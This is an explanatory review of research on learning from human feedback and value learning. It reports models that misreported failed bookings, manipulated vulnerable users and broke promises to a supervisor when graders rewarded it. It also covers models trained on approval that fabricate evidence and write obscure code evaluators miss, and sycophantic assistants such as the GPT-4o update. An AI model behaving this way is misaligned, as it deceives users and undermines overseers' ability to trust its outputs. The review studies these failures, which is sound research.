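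Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers. They could see the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments and did not know which model had produced an output. The researchers had hired 45 freelancers and 20 students, but dropped those who were careless, cheated or simply agreed with the model during a practice phase.

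### Changes in approval, error and false positives

Correctness barely improved in any of the three training runs, but approval rose in all of them.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

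With two answers to choose from, evaluators who got 58.5% of their judgments wrong would have done better by tossing a coin.

Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only on questions that both the original and the trained model got wrong. Otherwise, the rate could have risen just because training had corrected the mistakes on easy questions and left those on hard questions, which evaluators are more likely to miss. The restriction leaves roughly 100 wrong outputs per model in each run, so the sampling error on each rise is about 7 points. Rises of 18 to 24 points are unlikely to be due to chance, but their exact size is uncertain.

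The approval figure for the task-specific run is surprisingly low. About half of the answers were wrong, so a 24-point increase in their approval rate alone should have raised overall approval by about 12 points, twice the actual rise. By the approval formula, evaluators probably also approved around 10 points fewer of the right answers. A developer who saw only the modest rise in approval would not have known that evaluators had become worse at judging both right and wrong answers.

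Carelessness does not explain the results. Evaluators used the full three minutes for both reading models and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds against 540). Error rates rose for most evaluators in each of the three runs (71%, 76% and 90%; p = 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049), so the effect did not come from a few gullible people.

The researchers also trained models directly on correctness and had people judge them on a sample of 160 questions. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had under the stand-in rewards, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading task, the model had learned to pick better answers but not to explain them better, and evaluators often said they were unsure. A comparison based on approval alone would have favored the models trained on the stand-in rewards, even though their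 correctness had hardly improved.

### How the trained models misled people

Both reading models made up evidence, but the original model's was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, while the trained model produced convincing quotations. For a question about open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong answer with invented passages that named researchers and put the economic benefit in the billions, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The original model sometimes started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and the flaws in their reasoning were harder to see.

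The trained programming model wrote code with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators struggled to follow it and relied on running tests, which the code often passed. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clear layout made the mistake easy to find. The trained model also made fewer of the errors that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

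Wen and colleagues then tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity, but their method did little better than guessing. A similar method had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write such code.

### How far the result applies to teachers

The models were small and are now old, so the figures in the table are a poor estimate of how often people miss current systems' mistakes. A passage of 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes to read, but evaluators had only three, which probably helps explain why they approved more than 40% of wrong answers even before the models were trained on approval. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test more or less capable evaluators.

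In the programming run, the model earned its reward by passing simple tests, not by winning human approval. After training, people who used simple tests to judge programs approved more of its mistakes. This is good evidence that training against a weak check makes the check even weaker, but only indirect evidence about training on people's ratings.

The evaluators also were not teaching the models their own preferences. So the results are more relevant to outputs a teacher can't easily check, such as a robot's written description of the rule it has learned, than to whether an owner likes a path they can see.

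### The dispute over the missing passages

A more serious objection is that the reading model had little chance of being right. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found in the experiment's code that training had cut the passages to under 500 tokens. GPT-4o judged that the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the questions in about 86–88% of cases. The reward model was not given the passages, so it could not reliably reward correct answers, and the model being trained could gain much more by arguing better than by answering better. When they reran the original set-up, the trained models each gave a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

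They also found flaws in the programming task, where training cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model. They switched to the newer Llama 3.1 8B, had it reason before answering, and gave the full passages to both it and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the training reward rose. Most of the improvement therefore came from access to the full passages, but the original fall in accuracy also depended on the older model or its prompts.

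According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team replied that it had limited the information deliberately, since real evaluators can't check long texts either. The critics object that the paper never mentions this. Their objection is not quite fair for the reward model, because an appendix lists its inputs and the passage is not among them. But few readers would have noticed, and the main text presents the training as a standard procedure.

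The criticism considerably weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. A competent developer would normally give a model the text it is asked about, and when the model had the text, training on the same kind of reward made it more accurate.

This does not show what happens to the false positive rate, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation. They looked for cases where the training reward rose while accuracy fell. As in the earlier example of blunders and plausible errors, a learner can become more accurate while its remaining mistakes become harder to catch. Their corrected model still got 28% of answers wrong, and they did not measure how many of those a person would have accepted as correct.

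Missing information is also common in value learning. A robot that has only had lessons with the laptop at the edge of the desk can't tell which rule its owner has in mind. Training it on the owner's approval anyway would make its situation more like the original reading model's than the corrected one's.

### A test with a language model as the judge

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured accuracy and false positives, using a language model in place of human evaluators. A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered school maths problems without showing its working, then judged its own answers without an answer key. Training favoured the answers it had accepted. The share of accepted answers rose from 72% to 94%, but accuracy stayed at about 20%. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the model accepted, rose from 65% to 91%. When Zhou used the answer key as the reward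 instead, acceptance was not inflated and accuracy improved slightly.

When the model could show its working, the gap between acceptance and accuracy was much smaller, at about 9 points after training. The model started at 84% accuracy on these problems. The judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers, so the gap was small because there were fewer wrong answers, not because the judge had become good at catching them. This result comes from a single training run.

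Other judges made the same errors. Gemma, a model from a different family, accepted 76% of the wrong answers before training and 92% afterwards. Requiring three judges from different families to agree lowered the rate, but it still rose from 44% to 55% over training.

Having the judge commit to its own solution before seeing the answer nearly solved the problem. It then accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was asked to recompute the solution while looking at the answer. This worked because the judge could solve about 93% of those problems. A human teacher could similarly write down the behaviour they want before seeing what the learner does. The method would help less with questions the teacher can't answer alone.

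### When the right answer is unwelcome

In the reading task, evaluators had no reason to prefer one answer to the other, so a model with enough information could please them by being right. But a customer asking about a product usually hopes for a particular answer. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in a virtual shop, using assistants trained with RLHF for immediate user satisfaction. The customer wanted a feature such as 5G and could see only the prices. The researchers controlled what the assistant knew about the cheapest product.

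When the product lacked the feature, Llama-3-8B claimed the feature was present in 11.8% of cases before training and 67.9% afterwards. When the assistant had no information about the feature, such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. Ignorance could explain some of the second increase but not the first, where the assistant had the correct information. Liang and colleagues also estimated what the model treated as true from the probabilities it gave when questioned directly. They concluded that it had become less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it.

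These percentages are rates of false claims and do not show how many customers believed the claims. But a customer who sees only the price can't check the claim before buying, so a rating given at that point will mostly reflect whether the customer liked the answer.

An earlier paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), found that models repeatedly trained on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from simulated users could tailor their behaviour to the user giving the rating. Carroll is also one of the critics of the reading experiment, and they accept that training on user feedback can create an incentive to mislead people.

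One simulated user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed where the user could not see it. The model tended to get a thumbs-down when it admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to discourage the user from travelling. The researchers then had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the model discouraged users instead, which was harder to detect.

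In simulated therapy conversations, the researchers made only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave them that encouragement, but behaved appropriately with everyone else. An average over all users would barely show this change. For example, if every teacher approved 30% of a learner's mistakes before training, and 2% of teachers approved all of them afterwards, the overall false positive rate would rise only from 30% to 31.4%. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity also did not distinguish the trained model from the original.

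The researchers decided in advance which users would reward harmful replies, so the experiment can't show how common such users are. It does show that a model that started out behaving safely could find and exploit them within a few rounds of training. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about a paid evaluator but can learn a lot about a user from the conversation. A learner taught by one person has even more opportunity to learn what that person likes to hear.

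### Following the grader against the user

The models in these experiments had at most 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from a large commercial training run. The researchers studied four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They examined whether the model did what users and developers wanted or what it expected its grader, the automated process that scores outputs, to reward.

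These two motives usually lead to the same behaviour, so the researchers had to separate them. They took two copies of a checkpoint and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code while users prefer double ones. The other learned the reverse. The measure of grader-following is

grader gap = (rate of single marks when the grader prefers them) − (rate of single marks when users prefer them).

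A model that ignores both preferences has a gap of 0, and one that always follows the grader has a gap of 1. Using opposing preferences is important because, if the documents described only the grader's taste, a model might adopt it simply by assuming that users shared it.

The researchers repeated this with two other coding-style choices, and with company leaders or an invented EU law in place of users. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the early to the late checkpoints against all three alternatives, though the increase was uncertain on some sets. Comparisons that left out the grader changed much less, so the model had not merely become more responsive to authority in general.

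Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete its task. The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the company's leaders wanted honesty. It broke the promise 9% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders wanted the task finished. The early checkpoint's figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points between the two checkpoints.

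To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, that they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but for the version trained to please users, it put the grader slightly ahead of users on three of four sets of tasks. They attribute this to that version's weak training. The method also found a much larger grader gap in a version that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led it to cheat on coding tests. On one style choice, that version's average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

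The o3 results come from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks, and the grader was a program, so they don't show that training on a teacher's ratings would have the same effect. They also include no false positive rates. But the late checkpoint was mostly honest when it had learned that honesty would be rewarded. This is a problem for checks against right answers, because a good score on a test that a model recognises as graded may not predict what it does elsewhere.

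In most value learning, the teacher is both the user and the grader. This makes it harder to tell whether a learner is trying to give the teacher what they want or what they will rate highly, because both kinds of learner behave identically as long as the teacher can judge the result. Researchers could tell them apart only in cases where the teacher's rating is likely to be wrong and someone has established the right answer by other means.

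## User ratings of deployed assistants

Williams and colleagues trained their models on ratings from simulated users, but a company with a popular chatbot can train on ratings from real ones. Real users ask about their own problems and act on the answers. There are also far more of them than researchers could recruit for an experiment, but most of their questions have no answer key.

### The GPT-4o update

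On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, its chatbot with about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025) says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account.

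When OpenAI trains a model with reinforcement learning, it scores responses with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

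Before the release, the model generally did well on automated tests of maths, coding and chat behaviour, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, not harm to ordinary users from too much agreement. In a trial with a small number of ChatGPT users, people seemed to like the new model. The only warning came from experts who tried it by hand, some of whom said its behaviour felt slightly off. Their concerns were more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the experts' impressions and released the model.

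The trial was a weak check because one of its measures was thumbs ratings, which training had just begun to reward. Trials of this kind normally give people the old or new version at random, so they can show that an update raised ratings. But without an independent judgment of the answers, OpenAI could not tell whether the model was right more often (a higher p in the approval formula) or users were approving more of its mistakes (a higher f).

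User feedback also helped to expose the problem. OpenAI watched early usage, internal signals and feedback for two days after the release, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI does not say whether thumbs ratings fell or whether the useful feedback was written complaints.

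OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to give hands-on testing more weight. It said it would block a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if user trials looked good. It also promised to revise how it uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily. This would help when users later regret following bad advice, but not when they never find out that the advice was bad.

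The episode is good evidence that a large company can release a sycophantic model because users like it, but weaker evidence about what made the model sycophantic. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account gives figures from the trial or compares the update with a version trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### Ratings of conversations that put users at risk

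Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where several of the researchers worked. They looked for three risks: Claude distorting a user's beliefs, the user handing moral judgments over to it, and the user letting it make personal decisions. In severe cases, Claude confirmed delusions about surveillance, or users had it write every message to a romantic interest.

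Language models read the conversations to protect privacy. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out those with little relevance, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded each risk in the rest as absent, mild, moderate or severe. In 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025, Opus 4.5 graded the risk of distorted beliefs as severe in about 1 in 1,300, of handing over moral judgments in 1 in 2,100 and of handing over decisions in 1 in 6,000. An experiment with 500 ordinary conversations would probably contain no severe case of any of these risks.

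The ratings came from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the sample as a whole.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. The share of thumbs-up ratings was well below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values or adopted moral judgments that were not their own, but above average when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. This fits the worry about long-term satisfaction, since a user who still holds the false belief has no reason to lower the rating.

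The contrast is less informative than it looks, because the signs of harm partly reflected how satisfied users were. Users who had acted against their values were identified by remarks such as "I regretted it instantly", so their low ratings are unsurprising. Signs of a false belief included "you've opened my eyes", which is close to praise. The result for moral judgments is especially uncertain because, while developing the classifier for this kind of harm, the researchers found no real examples to check it against.

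A user who rates a risky conversation highly isn't necessarily mistaken. In another part of the study, a language model graded two replies to a parent whose toddler was having a tantrum because the television was off. Both recommended sticking to the time limit. The grader classed one as disempowering because it gave firm instructions, and the other as acceptable because it added that the parent knew the child best. If a parent prefers the first, that reflects how they like to receive advice and isn't a false positive in the sense of the approval formula. The risk of distorted beliefs is closest to a measure of correctness, because it depends on whether Claude confirmed doubtful or false claims.

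The grades were also approximate. One person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, and Opus 4.5 gave the same grade 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. A one-level difference can matter because the ratings analysis counted conversations graded moderate as risky, but not those graded mild.

Unlike in the persona experiments, nobody randomly assigned users to risky and ordinary conversations, and most users never rate anything. Anthropic says in its summary that people are more likely to rate very good or very bad conversations. Suppose 80% of users are happy with each kind of conversation. If happy users rate 1% of ordinary conversations and unhappy users rate 4%, only half of the ratings will be thumbs-up. If both groups rate 4% of risky conversations, perhaps because these are more personal, 80% of those ratings will be thumbs-up. Risky conversations would then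 seem far more popular, although users liked both kinds equally. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, so it isn't just a difference between coding and personal advice, but willingness to rate could still differ between risky and ordinary conversations within a subject.

A thumbs-up also covers the whole conversation and does not show how the user would have rated a more cautious reply. To compare replies directly, the researchers wrote 360 test conversations that invited risky answers and sampled 32 replies to each. They then picked the replies that scored highest on a reward model Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing by these scores did not change the share of risky replies much, so training on a broader set of goals may remove some of the bias in raw ratings. But this selection did not reverse the bias, and the grader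 was noisy.

### How far stored preferences favour agreement

Collections of past comparisons avoid some of these problems, because each rater saw at least two answers to the same message. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) uses three such collections. The first consists of votes from the Chatbot Arena website. In the second, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer as if the request were their own. In the third, Community Alignment, people in five countries chose among four answers.

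The researchers had a language model identify each claim the user made, judge whether it was valid, and rate the answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The first three rows of the table show, in percentage points, how much more often the preferred answer was the more validating of the two than the less validating. The last two rows compare how often preferred and rejected answers wrongly agreed or wrongly objected.

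| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unwarranted agreement | +2.3 | +2.0 | +0.1 |
| Unwarranted objection | −2.5 | −4.1 | −0.7 |

Ties were the most common result in all three collections, and part of the preference for agreement was a preference for answers that did not wrongly contradict the user. In Chatbot Arena, the gap for unwarranted objection was twice as large as the gap for unwarranted agreement. If people simply rewarded flattery, they would favour validating answers whether or not the user was right, and the gap for unwarranted agreement would be much larger.

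The serious exception in the table is that when Chatbot Arena users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the answers they preferred were much more likely to validate those claims. These voters were real users choosing between answers for themselves, so they are more like teachers than crowdworkers playing a role are. Sycophancy may therefore be strongest where the rater has a personal stake, but the collections also differ in topics, models and instructions.

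Grader errors may also make the measured gaps in unwarranted agreement smaller than the true ones. On a sample of the stored comparisons, the main grader flagged unwarranted agreement in 42% of answers, while two other language models flagged it in 32% and 31%. All three rated preferred answers as more validating on average. But if a grader has the same error rates on preferred and rejected answers, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by t − f, where t is here the share of answers with unwarranted agreement that the grader flags, and f is the share of other answers that it wrongly flags. If those rates were 80% and 20%, a true gap of 3.8 points would be measured as 2.3.

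Even a small gap can grow when developers train on it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that data full of valid claims could teach a model to agree in general, much as Soubki and colleagues found with their arithmetic questions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on the human choices, but they suggest checking which kinds of claim a dataset contains and rebalancing it before training.

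Sycophancy can also increase without further training. OpenAI had noticed that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a general effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user just before that user's message. Unwarranted agreement rose in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. GPT-4o's rate rose from about 28% to 46%. The messages were designed to provoke sycophancy, so the rates do not describe normal use. The increase still matters for value learning because a learner is supposed to build such a profile of its teacher.

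### Stated priorities and rewarded features

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared people's ratings of AI answers with what they said they valued, which might seem a way around the biases in their ratings. It used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Participants first rated how important various qualities were in an AI's answers. They then held about six conversations each, and began each one by rating answers from up to four models to the same message on a scale from 1 to 100. The analysis covered 1,396 people, 29,347 answers and seven of the qualities.

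Participants said that helpful and factual answers mattered most. Length, which the survey had not asked about, was the measured feature most strongly associated with their ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others received 5.6 more points, after allowing for differences such as which model wrote it. Refusals and disclaimers lowered ratings. Participants gave safety an average importance of 80 out of 100, but phrases expressing caution had almost no effect on their ratings.

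Chen and colleagues then tested whether people who cared more about a quality also rewarded it more. They matched each quality with a feature of the text, such as the density of numbers and names for factuality. On average, people who considered a quality more important did not reward the matching feature detectably more. But the link appeared when the researchers used other participants' impressions of each model instead of text features. People who ranked factuality high gave relatively higher ratings to models that others had found factual.

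So the stated priorities were informative, and the first test failed at least partly because counting numbers and names is a poor measure of factuality. The count was almost unrelated to which answers people perceived as factual, and length was a better predictor. Steyvers and colleagues showed that extra words can make people more confident in an answer without making it more accurate. Someone who sincerely values facts can therefore try to reward them and end up rewarding length. We can't tell from PRISM how often this happened, because nobody checked whether the answers were true.

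People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. Their rankings of the seven abstract qualities added no detectable information about how they weighted length. A learner that needs to know how much detail its teacher wants should probably ask about detail directly, rather than ask how much the teacher values helpfulness.

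The models in PRISM are old and gave short answers, with a median of 57 words. At that length, extra words often add something useful, so the preference for longer answers may not hold for current models.

### Substance and flattery in recent votes

In contrast to older votes, Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* (2026) found that more verbose answers won slightly less often. People also complained about "walls of text". The report draws on 23,707 people in Britain and the United States who each talked to two unnamed models at a time and picked a winner. Its data run to June 2026 and cover 51 models and more than 50,000 decisive votes.

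Prolific found that votes for a more effective answer that was neither longer nor more flattering outnumbered votes for a less effective answer that was longer or more flattering by 2.49 to 1. The ratio excludes all other votes. It is also not based on gold labels, because language models scored how effective and how flattering each answer was. If those models overrate convincing mistakes as people do, some of the votes counted as wins for the more effective answer were really wins for surface appeal.

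Prolific supplies paid participants to researchers and AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that human ratings are worth buying. It also keeps the conversations private to stop developers from training on them, so outsiders can't rescore them.

In its report, an answer that was one standard deviation more sycophantic had 1.12 times the odds of winning, with the general strength of the two models held fixed. In an otherwise even contest, it would win about 53% of the time, compared with about 56% for an answer that was one standard deviation more effective. Raters therefore rewarded effectiveness more than sycophancy, but they rewarded both, and the reward for sycophancy was nearly the same however effective the answer was.

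Without the adjustment for model strength, the odds ratio for sycophancy was higher, at 1.33, which suggests that the stronger models got somewhat higher sycophancy scores. Prolific instead attributes most of the difference to weak models that happen to be sycophantic. That seems backwards, because weak models lose more often, which should make sycophancy look less rewarding in the unadjusted figures. Either way, a developer who trained on the raw votes would reward flattery more than users do when they compare equally strong models.

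Prolific then ranked the models again after removing the estimated effects of flattery, length and unjustified confidence. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.99 with the original. The ratings could therefore be safe for ranking these models, but training on them could still make every model more flattering. The ranking would stay the same if flattery increased equally in all of them. But both rankings use the same votes, so their close match can't show that either puts the more correct models first.

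## Studies that score the learner against a known goal or held-out choices

Value-learning researchers can test whether a learner is correct in two ways. They can assign participants a goal, have them teach it, and compare what the learner picked up with that goal. Or they can have participants teach their own preferences and then label new cases, and check whether the learner predicts those labels. Both designs score the learner independently of how the teacher felt about the lesson. Thumbs ratings and stored votes don't provide a correct answer to compare against, because nobody has established what each user wanted.

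### Teaching a goal that the researchers chose

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) taught people to judge the driving of a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50. Each move cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick, and some squares had a coin worth $1 or a roadblock that cost $1. Participants drove the van on practice maps and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short routes. The researchers dropped people who failed a comprehension test or who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one, which left 1,812 choices from 50 people.

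A program then learned a reward function from the choices without access to the dollar values. To score it, the researchers worked out the best way to drive according to the learned function and calculated what that driving would earn in true dollars. The score, in the form the group gives in a later paper, is

score = (learned driving − random driving) / (best driving − random driving),

where each term is average earnings. A score of 0 is no better than driving at random, 1 is perfect, and the researchers counted anything above 0.9 as near-optimal.

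The learner has to assume something about how people turn a goal into an answer. Most methods assume that they prefer the route with the higher sum of rewards. Suppose one van moves two squares towards the destination and another moves two squares away from it. Both have spent $2, so the sum rule treats them as equal, but most people would prefer the first. Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge the quality of the decisions, meaning how much each move gives up compared with the best move available. (They call this amount the route's regret, which is different from the regret of a learned reward function.)

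The decision rule predicted people's choices better than the sum rule did. It gave the choices they made a geometric mean probability of 57%, compared with 54% for the sum rule and 50% for guessing. The decision rule also led to near-optimal driving more often when the program learned from batches of about 18 to 90 choices. With about 180 choices or more, both rules always led to near-optimal driving. As with the two algorithms that Kharyal and colleagues compared, a questionnaire about the lesson could not have detected the difference between the rules.

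Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested on the same delivery task whether teachers could learn to answer the way a learner assumes. One experiment, with nine people per group, varied only the wording of the question. People asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" followed the sum rule more closely than those asked "Which path do you prefer?" (p < 0.05), although both groups had learned the same dollar values. Answers therefore depend partly on how the question is worded, even when the goal is fixed and the teacher knows it exactly.

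In another experiment, ten people per group practised applying one of the rules. Those who practised the sum rule followed it much more closely than an untrained group (p < 0.01), but the program learned comparatively poor reward functions from their answers. The researchers attribute this to gaps in what such answers can reveal. If every move earned $1 instead of costing $1, the best plan would be to drive around forever, but comparisons of sums wouldn't show the change because the difference between any two routes of equal length would stay the same. A teacher in this group could therefore have been right to report following the instructions well even if the program had learned the wrong goal.

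Self-reports were more informative about whether teachers had followed the rule. In a follow-up, people learned a rule in the delivery game and then had to apply it to a different game. Those taught the sum rule, which is easier to calculate, reported focusing better and following their rule better than those taught the decision rule. Only the sum-rule group's answers moved detectably towards the rule they had practised. Yet training on either rule led to better reward functions than no training.

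### Ease ratings beside the learned reward

In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), participants also taught someone else's goal. Thirty-six people learned to calculate how tasty a mushroom was from features such as its colour, shape and smell. They then answered 30 questions, five for each of six scoring rules. One group only chose the better of two mushrooms. A second group also said which was better on each feature. A third also described in words which features mattered, so the learner could infer that the others didn't.

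The researchers scored each learned reward function by the probability it gave to the mushroom that was truly best. Answers from the third group produced the most accurate functions, especially when only a few features mattered. But neither the second group (p = 0.08) nor the third (p = 0.77) differed significantly from the first in agreeing that "I could accurately communicate the best mushroom". Each person had tried only one method, so they had nothing to compare it with.

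The second group found describing their preferences more challenging than the first group did (p = 0.02), felt more frustrated (p = 0.01) and took longer (p = 0.03). The third group showed no such differences, which is odd because, according to the paper, they answered the same questions as the second group and also wrote a description. With 12 people per group, chance differences between the groups could explain this. The study is therefore weak evidence that richer questions require no extra effort from teachers.

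*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison. It used a simulated robot arm that carried coffee across a table with a laptop on it. Twelve participants had to teach the robot to keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and keep away from the laptop and a nearby person. The robot had already seen demonstrations from a simulated teacher who ignored only the laptop in one case and only the person in the other. Participants then answered ten pairwise comparisons for each case.

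The researchers varied the robot's starting point and whether participants received a hint. In the basic version, the robot relied on everything it had inferred from the demonstrations, including its misleading impression of the neglected aim. In the improved version, it kept what the demonstrations had taught well, started from scratch on the neglected aim and assumed that irrelevant objects such as an apple didn't matter. The hint told participants which aim the robot was unsure about and asked them to focus on it. Each participant tried all four combinations.

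| Version | Learned reward compared with basic | Workload (0–100) | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | – | 24.7 | 2.75 |
| Improved starting point | Higher (p = 0.003) | 25.1 | 3.00 |
| Hint | Higher (p = 0.001) | 17.6 | 2.17 |
| Both | Higher (p < 0.001) | 17.2 | 2.08 |

The robot learned similar rewards from the improved starting point alone and the hint alone (p = 0.976 for the difference). With the hint, participants rated the questions as easier to answer (p = 0.002), their purpose as clearer (p = 0.026) and the workload as lower (p = 0.002). The starting point had no detectable overall effect on any of these ratings, and the version that used it alone had the worst average rank, although the ranks did not differ significantly (p = 0.231). A developer relying on the questionnaires would have had no reason to keep the improved starting point, even though the robot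 learned about as much from it as from the hint.

This is probably because teachers can rate only what they experience. The hint changed how they answered, while the starting point mostly changed which paths the robot showed and how it used the answers.

The hint's benefit may also fade during the lesson. In simulations with one neglected aim, learners that used hints improved quickly and then got worse, because answers about a single aim don't show how to balance it against the others. Real teachers would probably still find such questions easy. One participant had already noticed the problem and wasn't sure "how much to prioritize" the named aim.

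The differences in learned reward are unusually large for a study of 12 people, partly because the researchers gave every participant the same flawed demonstrations. Using the same demonstrations makes the comparison precise, but the user study covers only one flawed set for each neglected aim.

### How close a learned reward function is to the true one

Researchers who know the true reward function still have to decide how to compare the learned one with it. In *Do we use the Right Measure?*, Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) reviewed the measures that robotics researchers use and found serious problems with the two main kinds.

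The first kind compares the weights. If w is the list of true weights and w′ the list of learned ones, their alignment is the cosine of the angle between them:

alignment = (w · w′) / (|w| |w′|).

It is 1 when the two lists give the features the same relative importance, and 0 when they are at right angles. (The alignment score in the Lunar Lander study was a different measure.)

The second kind compares behaviour. The robot picks the path that is best according to the learned weights, and the researchers calculate what this path is worth under the true weights. With R for reward under the true weights,

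regret = R(best path) − R(chosen path)

relative reward = R(chosen path) / R(best path).

A perfect learner has a regret of 0 and a relative reward of 1. If all rewards are negative, as when they represent costs, the ratio is inverted so that 1 is still the best score.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora give an example in which a robot drives to a goal and its owner cares equally about a short route and a smooth one. The true weights are (0.5, 0.5). Estimate A is (0.4, 0.6) and estimate B is (0.6, 0.4). A's alignment is

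(0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6) / (0.707 × 0.721) = 0.98,

and B's is the same by symmetry. Both are about 11 degrees away from the truth. The robot then has to drive to two different goals.

| Weights | Route 1: reward | Regret | Relative reward | Route 2: reward | Regret | Relative reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | −5.84 | 0 | 1 | −3.39 | 0 | 1 |
| A | −5.92 | 0.08 | 0.986 | −3.56 | 0.17 | 0.952 |
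| B | −6.36 | 0.52 | 0.918 | −3.39 | 0 | 1 |

Estimate A is better on the first route and estimate B on the second, where B's path has the same reward as the best path. (The paper's table gives B's relative reward on the second route as .1, but its reward values imply 1.) Alignment therefore doesn't distinguish the two estimates on either route, and choosing between them by their behaviour scores on one route would give the wrong estimate for the other.

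This happens because behaviour can change abruptly as the weights change gradually. A robot may pass an obstacle on the left over a wide range of weights, then switch to the right at a certain point. That point can differ between routes, so an estimate close to the true weights can be on the wrong side of it for one route but not for another.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove two theorems about how bad this can get:

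- However close to 1 the alignment is, as long as it is below 1, there is no limit on the regret.
- However close to 1 the relative reward is in training, as long as it is below 1, there are test problems where the only guaranteed minimum is 0.

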